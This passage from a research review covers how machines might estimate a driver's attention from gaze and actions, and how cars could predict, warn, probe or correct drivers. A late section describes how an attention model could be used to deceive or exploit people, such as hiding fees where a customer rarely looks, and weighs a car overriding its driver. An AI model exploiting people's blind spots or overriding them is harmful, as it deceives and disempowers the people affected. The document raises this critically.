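With only 11 drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in looking. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because a driver who had not taken in the motorcycle might keep searching for a second vehicle. Robbins and colleagues reply that drivers typically looked at the motorcycle, then at the car on the other side, then at the road ahead, which does not seem like an extra search. Whichever explanation is right, an observer who assumed that drivers were aware of what they looked at would have been wrong about all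 11.

Looking away also gives the scene time to change. In *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss*, researchers altered the scene at an intersection while the driver looked towards the other side. Even people with normal sight missed some changes, and some people missed many more than others.

### Awareness that builds up and fades

Before co-writing the paper on attention-aware inverse planning, Gopinath and Rosman worked with colleagues to estimate "attended awareness" in *MAAD* (2021). They defined it as the parts of a scene that a person has recently attended to and is probably still aware of. Their neural network takes a video of the road and an imprecise record of the person's gaze, and produces a map of awareness. Training encourages the map's values to rise where the person looks, move with the objects in the video, and fade gradually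 afterwards.

For training data, they recorded 24.5 hours of gaze from 23 people who watched driving videos with their heads on a chin rest. The viewers had to look out for hazards, as a safety driver in an autonomous car would. In some sessions the researchers blurred the video, turned it upside down, or added text for the viewer to read, to imitate the effects of distraction or difficulty.

Annotators, rather than the viewers themselves, judged what the viewers were aware of. They watched nearly 54,000 clips of about ten seconds each, with the viewer's gaze marked, and rated on a five-point scale whether the viewer was aware of a particular spot. They would probably have rated many of the 11 unreported motorcycles as noticed. The network learned to reproduce such ratings, so its accuracy measures agreement with annotators, not with what the viewers were actually aware of.

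On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's mean squared error was 0.138 at a moderate level of gaze noise, compared with 0.425 for a simpler method that spread each look over the surrounding area. The simpler method is a weak baseline, because always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, and of 0.125 if the annotators had used all five ratings equally often. Gopinath and colleagues present the work as a starting point and leave studies of people controlling real vehicles to later research.

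A driver can also be aware of an object without understanding it. *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calculates the probability that a driver has looked at each object, then uses a separate model of how the driver interprets the scene and expects it to develop. The separate model would help with the Californian who sees the ice but thinks it harmless, because a gaze record alone would not reveal his mistake.

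### Eye movements and decisions on real roads

*Active Sensing Shapes Real-World Decision-Making through Dynamic Evidence Accumulation* (Lu, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses over 370 minutes of real driving with eye tracking, from the same collection that supplied the videos for *MAAD*. It examines moments when a driver was considering a lane change or following another car. In the model, evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold, and a vehicle contributes more evidence while the driver is looking at it.

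When the traffic clearly favoured one choice, drivers decided faster and switched their gaze between vehicles less often. So a driver who makes few glances may be inattentive or may have an easy decision, and an observer has to analyse the scene to tell which.

The last look before a decision was also related to the choice. Drivers were more likely to change lanes if they had last looked at the car behind in the target lane than if they had last looked at the one in front, and more likely to slow down if they had last looked at the car ahead. This does not prove that the last look influenced the choice, because a driver who has already decided to change lanes may check behind as a final precaution. Lu and colleagues also used eye movements to help identify when drivers were considering a lane change, so this selection may have affected the pattern.

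### Multiplying in the gaze

Let $g$ be a record of which objects the driver looked at. An observer can add it to the likelihood of a trip by including the probability of that record under each construal:

$$P(\zeta,g \mid \lambda) \propto \sum_C P(g \mid C,s_1)\,\Big[\prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\,\pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1)$$

This is a direct extension of the formula that Banerjee and colleagues use for actions alone. No published study seems to have tested it.

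Consider again the driver who has the ice in mind on 28% of trips, and who makes a detour with probability 0.95 if so and 0.05 if not. Suppose that this driver looks at the ice with probability 0.95 when it is in mind. For the other trips, borrow the figure for unreported motorcycles, 11 out of 16 or 0.69. (Using it for ice is only an illustration.)

| What the observer has seen | Probability that the driver has the ice in mind |
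|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 28% |
| A look at the ice | 35% |
| No look at the ice | 6% |
| A look, then a detour | 91% |
| A look, then straight across | 3% |
| No look, then a detour | 54% |
| No look, then straight across | 0.3% |

With these numbers, a look at the ice is weak evidence that the driver is attending to it, because drivers often look at things they fail to keep in mind. Not looking is much stronger evidence that the driver isn't, and the observer has it while the car is still approaching the ice. The driver's action is stronger evidence still, since it shows whether the ice affected the plan, but by then the car may already be on the ice.

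Gaze can also provide information that actions don't. In the overtaking example, a driver with no bias has the parked car in mind 27% of the time, and a driver with a weight of 3 for parked cars has it in mind 88% of the time. Both take the same route. If drivers look at the parked car on 95% of trips when they have it in mind and on 20% when they don't, the first driver will look on about 40% of trips and the second on about 86%. A modest number of trips would be enough to tell them apart.

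Eye tracking could also help determine whether the driver who avoids the ice on 30% of trips is inattentive or in a hurry. Under the assumptions in the table, a hurried driver who always has the ice in mind would look at it on 95% of trips, and an inattentive driver would look at it on 76%. If the driver failed to look on three trips out of ten, the odds would shift towards inattention by a factor of about 23, even though both explanations predict the same rate of detours.

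The nearest existing test used gaze to infer people's goals. *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studied 20 games of Ticket to Ride, in which players claim railway routes to connect cities named on secret cards. The system used a player's gaze to estimate how likely each route was to be a target, then multiplied that estimate by a measure of how well the player's moves fitted a plan that included the route. When the system could list ten of the 79 routes, its accuracy was 71% with gaze and 47% without. When it could name only one, its accuracy was 55% with gaze and 23% without. Adding gaze also produced earlier predictions in 17 of the 20 games.

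In the one game where gaze reduced accuracy, the players were trying to block each other, an aim the system's planner didn't include. These results support multiplying the two kinds of evidence, but the task was easier than driving because the routes stayed still on a screen and players had plenty of time to look at the ones they were considering.

Multiplication also requires that gaze and actions be independent once the construal is known. Singh and colleagues made a similar assumption about intentions, after discarding looks at routes the player had already claimed. In a car, the assumption fails most obviously if the observer counts every video frame as a new observation. A half-second look fills 15 frames at 30 frames per second. In the ice example, one look multiplies the odds of awareness by about 1.4, but counting its 15 frames as separate looks would multiply the odds by nearly 130.

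The model should also account for the time since the last look. In the experiment with motorcycles, the delay after a look was more than twice as long for the motorcycles drivers failed to report as for those they reported. A model that records only whether the driver looked would treat a look one second ago and a look ten seconds ago as equally good evidence. Researchers could estimate how quickly that evidence weakens by stopping a simulator at different times after a look and asking drivers what they remember.

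## What could an autonomous system do with an estimate of someone's attention?

Banerjee and colleagues argue that autonomous systems should take people's attentional biases into account. They have not built a system that does, and nobody seems to have fitted their method to human drivers. But researchers have built related systems that predict what people will do, warn them, or correct what they see. Tests of these systems give some idea of what bias weights could add.

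### Predicting what a partner will do

An autonomous car that predicts the driver ahead will overlook a merging van can drop back before that driver has to brake hard. To do this, it needs a model in which drivers can make mistakes.

The best-known evidence that such models matter comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which trained agents on a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver the soup. Agents that had practised only with other agents scored very well together but badly with a program that imitated human players. In one kitchen, their strategy usually relied on both cooks going round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way.

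When 60 people each played with one type of agent, the agent that had practised with an imitation of human players did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and roughly equalled the best of them in the other two. But a poor model of people can do harm. In simulation, a planning program did better when it had an exact model of its partner, but could do much worse with an inaccurate one because it got stuck in loops.

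Later work suggests that copying a few recorded players isn't enough. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), even the agents trained on human data make no real progress in the simplest kitchen if a person does something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that models its partner's strategy. In a study with 119 people, the agent scored higher than two strong alternatives.

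In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without any human data. It played with many simulated partners of varying skill in many computer-generated kitchens. It also had to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what the partner does. The researchers then had 73 people play with this agent and five others in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable. None of the other five had trained on recordings of people either, so the study doesn't show whether human data would have helped.

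This weakens the case for giving every cooperative machine an explicit model of human attention, since a machine can apparently learn to adapt by practising with varied partners. However, both cooks in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, and the simulated partners differed in skill and habits but had no built-in tendency to overlook certain objects. A car trained this way would need to practise with simulated drivers who miss things. Value-guided construal could simulate such drivers using a range of bias weights, even if nobody estimated the weights of a particular person.

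### Testing whether a stranger is paying attention

An autonomous car can't learn much about a stranger's habits by watching them drive past. Banerjee and colleagues needed 12 minutes of carefully chosen driving per simulated driver, but another car on the road may be in view for only a few seconds. The autonomous car would have to assume that a stranger overlooks what drivers typically overlook, or find a quicker way to learn their habits.

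Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues tried the second approach in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016). Their simulated car edges into a lane or an intersection, or brakes slightly, to see whether a human driver reacts. It chooses the movement it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most, while trying to avoid a collision.

Suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to the other driver being attentive or distracted. If it edges forward, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) If the driver doesn't slow down, the probability that they are distracted rises from 50% to 89%. If the driver slows down, it falls to 18%. On average, edging forward removes about 40% of the car's uncertainty, as measured by entropy. If the car stays where it is and both kinds of driver carry on, the probability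 stays at 50%.

Probing gave more accurate estimates than passive watching, both in simulation and in a study where people drove attentively or while distracted by a phone. But Sadigh and colleagues model a distracted driver as one who puts less weight on avoiding collisions. This predicts that the driver will fail to brake, but it treats a driver who hasn't noticed a car as one who cares less about hitting it. Probing also requires moving towards someone who may not be looking, and the researchers say further work must establish how people feel about it.

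### Waymo's model of a careful driver

Waymo uses a model of human limits for another purpose, to judge its own cars. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology developed. Waymo (2026) calls it ReD, for Reference Driver, and uses it to represent what a careful and competent person could do to avoid a crash.

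Active inference is a neuroscience theory in which people act to minimise surprise. A driver expects to stay in lane, keep up speed and not crash, so a likely collision is very surprising. The simulated driver keeps to a plan until enough surprise builds up, then looks for a better one. Schumann and colleagues removed or relaxed the model's limits one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Human limit in the model | What happened without it, or with less of it |
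|---|---|
| Can't detect small differences in speed at a distance | Braked sooner when the car ahead was far away |
| Is unsure where the other vehicle will go | Avoided every collision with oncoming and turning vehicles |
| Expects others to follow traffic rules until they clearly don't | Avoided nearly every collision with turning vehicles |
| Makes a new plan only after enough surprise has built up | Reacted much sooner, but often crashed when an oncoming car came only partly into the lane |
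| Compares only a limited number of plans | With ten times as many plans, crashes in the hardest oncoming scenario fell from 82.3% to 51.6% |
| Uses one foot for both pedals | Braked about 0.2 seconds sooner |

The researchers tested the model in three kinds of emergency. In the first, a car ahead brakes suddenly, and the model's reaction times closely followed the pattern in earlier studies of human drivers. In the second, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. Most people in a driving simulator crashed when the car headed straight for them, and so did the model. The researchers adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit these two cases, then kept them for the third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. In this third case, the model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of the 26 people who faced each version of it.

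The third test is the most convincing because the researchers had not fitted the model to it. But the results support the particular limits better than the underlying theory. In active inference, people also act to gain information, but removing this part of the model made almost no difference in these emergencies. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without it, their model would resemble a standard engineering method for planning under uncertainty.

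ReD predicts behaviour from limits that its designers assume, whereas attention-aware inverse planning estimates an individual's tendencies. Because ReD uses the same settings for every driver, its simulated reaction times vary less than people's do. ReD also leaves out distraction. In the harder version of the third emergency, about 10% of people crashed without any noticeable reaction, and the researchers suspect that some were distracted. Leaving out distraction makes sense in a benchmark, since a self-driving car should not get credit for beating somebody who wasn't looking, but a car that shares the road with distracted drivers would need a model that includes them.

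### When a warning is worth giving

A warning is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the annoyance and distraction it causes. Suppose a driver may have overlooked a cyclist. Let $p$ be the probability that they have, $L$ the expected loss if so, and $c$ the cost of a warning. If a warning always prevents the loss, then

$$\text{gain from warning} = pL - c$$

For example, suppose $L$ is 10 and $c$ is 2. If there is a 70% chance that the driver has overlooked the cyclist, warning gains 7 − 2 = 5 points. At a 10% chance, it loses 1 point, and at 20% it breaks even.

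The car could estimate the probability from a bias weight. The driver in the earlier worked example overlooked the ice on 72% of trips, while an unbiased driver would overlook it on 12%. With the same $L$ and $c$, the car should warn only the first driver. The 72% is a rough estimate, but its whole plausible range is above 20%, so the car should still warn this driver.

Personal estimates are more useful when unnecessary warnings do more harm, for example because drivers start to ignore them. Suppose half of all drivers are like the first driver and half like the second. Warning everyone gains 2.2 points per driver on average, and warning only the biased ones gains 2.6. If each warning subtracts 4 points instead, the gains fall to 0.2 and 1.6, so the advantage of warning only biased drivers grows from 0.4 to 1.4 points.

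Four of Banerjee's co-authors had earlier helped build a simulator for studying this problem, which Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues describe in *HMIway-env*. Its simulated drivers become distracted at random and then repeat their last action. A driver who accepts an alert is more likely to pay attention for a while. Training rewards the alert system for staying silent when the driver is already attentive. In early runs, a driver who readily accepted alerts was distracted less often, which the set-up more or less guarantees. More surprisingly, this driver also came closer to colliding with other cars than a less cautious driver who resisted alerts. The researchers suggest that the driver and alert system together could safely follow the car ahead more closely. If real drivers did the same, they would lose some of the safety that the alerts provide. The alerts were tested only on simulated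 drivers, while people watched video clips and judged how distracted and risky the driving looked.

Warnings also take time to understand. *Timing the Message* (2025) describes a program that tells a driver to slow down or speed up in a simulated highway merge. The program more often sent its message early enough for the driver to follow when it allowed for the time a message takes than when it assumed instant understanding. In the cyclist example, if only half the warnings came in time to help, the gain at 70% would fall from 5 points to 1.5, and the car should stay silent below 40%.

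Successful warnings can distort later estimates of a driver's attention. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that a car's questions and prompts change the behaviour it observes. If a car always warns its driver about cyclists, the driver will give them plenty of room. A method that ignored the warnings would estimate that the driver had no bias, and the car might then stop warning them. To avoid this, the car would have to include its own warnings in the forward model, or learn only from moments when it gave no warning or other prompt.

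### Correcting what a person sees

Instead of sounding an alarm, a system can change the information that reaches the person. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, built an assistant that chooses what to show by predicting what the user will believe after seeing it:

$$\tilde o = \arg\min_o D_{\text{KL}}\big(b(s)\,\|\,\hat b_H(s \mid o)\big)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the assistant's belief about the situation, and $\hat b_H(s \mid o)$ is the belief it expects the user to form after seeing $o$. The assistant picks the $o$ that brings the two closest together. It learns how users form beliefs by observing their actions in tasks with known goals. After that, it doesn't need to know a user's goal, because it leaves the choice of action to the user, unlike the earlier Lunar Lander assistant, which chose the actions itself.

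Twelve people tried it on four tasks. In the task most like an attentional bias, users on a small grid had to work out where they were from descriptions of nearby objects. The researchers had deliberately left some objects off the users' map, so hearing about those objects didn't help. The assistant learned from people's movements that they ignored these objects, and it described recognisable landmarks instead. Users reached their goals faster than they did without assistance.

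This shows that a system can learn from behaviour which objects people disregard, and use that to help them. But the experiment gave every participant the same artificial blind spot, and it pooled data from several participants because one person's data were too noisy to learn from. A car learning one driver's natural blind spots could not rely on a shared, artificial blind spot or on pooled data.

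Another task did involve natural errors that differed between people. In a version of Lunar Lander, players tended to land at an angle, perhaps because they underestimated how far the craft was tilting. The assistant exaggerated the tilt shown on the indicator by an amount that depended on the player, and players then kept the craft more level. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because they always played without assistance first. However, the researchers saw a sharp change when the assistance began.

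A car could use the same idea to outline cyclists on the windscreen for a driver who tends to miss them, though this is still a proposal. An outline seems safer than an exaggerated display, which would mislead a driver who had learned to correct for their own error.

### When a deliberate choice looks like an oversight

A system that expects people to make mistakes may misread a preference as a mistake. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked that also has tomatoes. An agent that had practised only with partners who made onion soup spoiled the plan of a person who wanted to make tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so the person's choice lowered the score, but they might have disliked onions.

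In a car, the damage depends on what the system does with its estimate. The table shows the expected gain from each response in the cyclist example, assuming a 70% chance that the driver has overlooked the cyclist and a loss of 10 points for taking control from a driver who has seen the cyclist.

| Response | Enough time to react to a warning | Too late for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
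| Warn | 5 | −2 |
| Take control | 4 | 4 |

If there is enough time, a warning is better than taking control because a driver who has seen the cyclist can ignore it. A warning is also safer if the estimate is wrong. If the true chance of an oversight is only 10%, an unnecessary warning loses 1 point on average, while taking control loses 8.

Another reason to leave the decision to the driver is that they may know something the model doesn't, for example that the cyclist has just waved them past. The car could ask, but the answer may be hard to interpret. Feng imagines a car that asks its driver to stop watching a film and look at some roadworks. The driver glances up and says they are ready, which may mean that they understand the situation or only that they are being cooperative. Asking whether a driver has seen a cyclist also draws attention to the cyclist, so the question works as a warning,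 but the answer is poor evidence of what the driver had noticed before.

Some situations leave no time for any of this. In one of Schumann and colleagues' simulations, a driver travelling at 15 metres per second covered 21 metres in the 1.4 seconds between the car ahead braking and starting to slow down themselves. Listening to a question and answering it would take longer. Feng proposes that the car should plan its questions and its driving together, so that it stays safe while it waits for an answer. For instance, it could slow down gently as it asks. This would give the driver time to object if their choice was deliberate, and more room to stop if they had missed something.

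### Exploiting blind spots and storing them

A system that can predict what people overlook could also exploit it. Reddy and colleagues describe their method as tricking people into the correct belief, but replacing the true belief in their formula with a false one would make it a way to deceive them. A shopping website could put a fee where a particular customer rarely looks. Attentive people could be exploited too. A car that had learned which drivers always brake when it edges into their lane could push in ahead of them. The mathematics is the same for these uses as for the helpful ones, so any protection has to come from what designers choose to optimise and what the law allows.

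Bias weights stored under a driver's name are also personal data, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A driver who regularly misses vehicles on one side may have lost part of their visual field, so the weights could expose a medical condition that the driver doesn't know about. An insurer might want the weights to set prices, and a lawyer might want them after a crash. Keeping them inside the car would reduce these risks.

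A profile that works well on familiar trips may also become wrong, Feng warns, because drivers' habits change and software updates change what a car can do. A driver who has a near miss with a cyclist may start looking out for cyclists the same day, while the weights still reflect months of overlooking them. The car would keep giving warnings the driver no longer needs, and if it could take control, it might override someone who had seen the cyclist.
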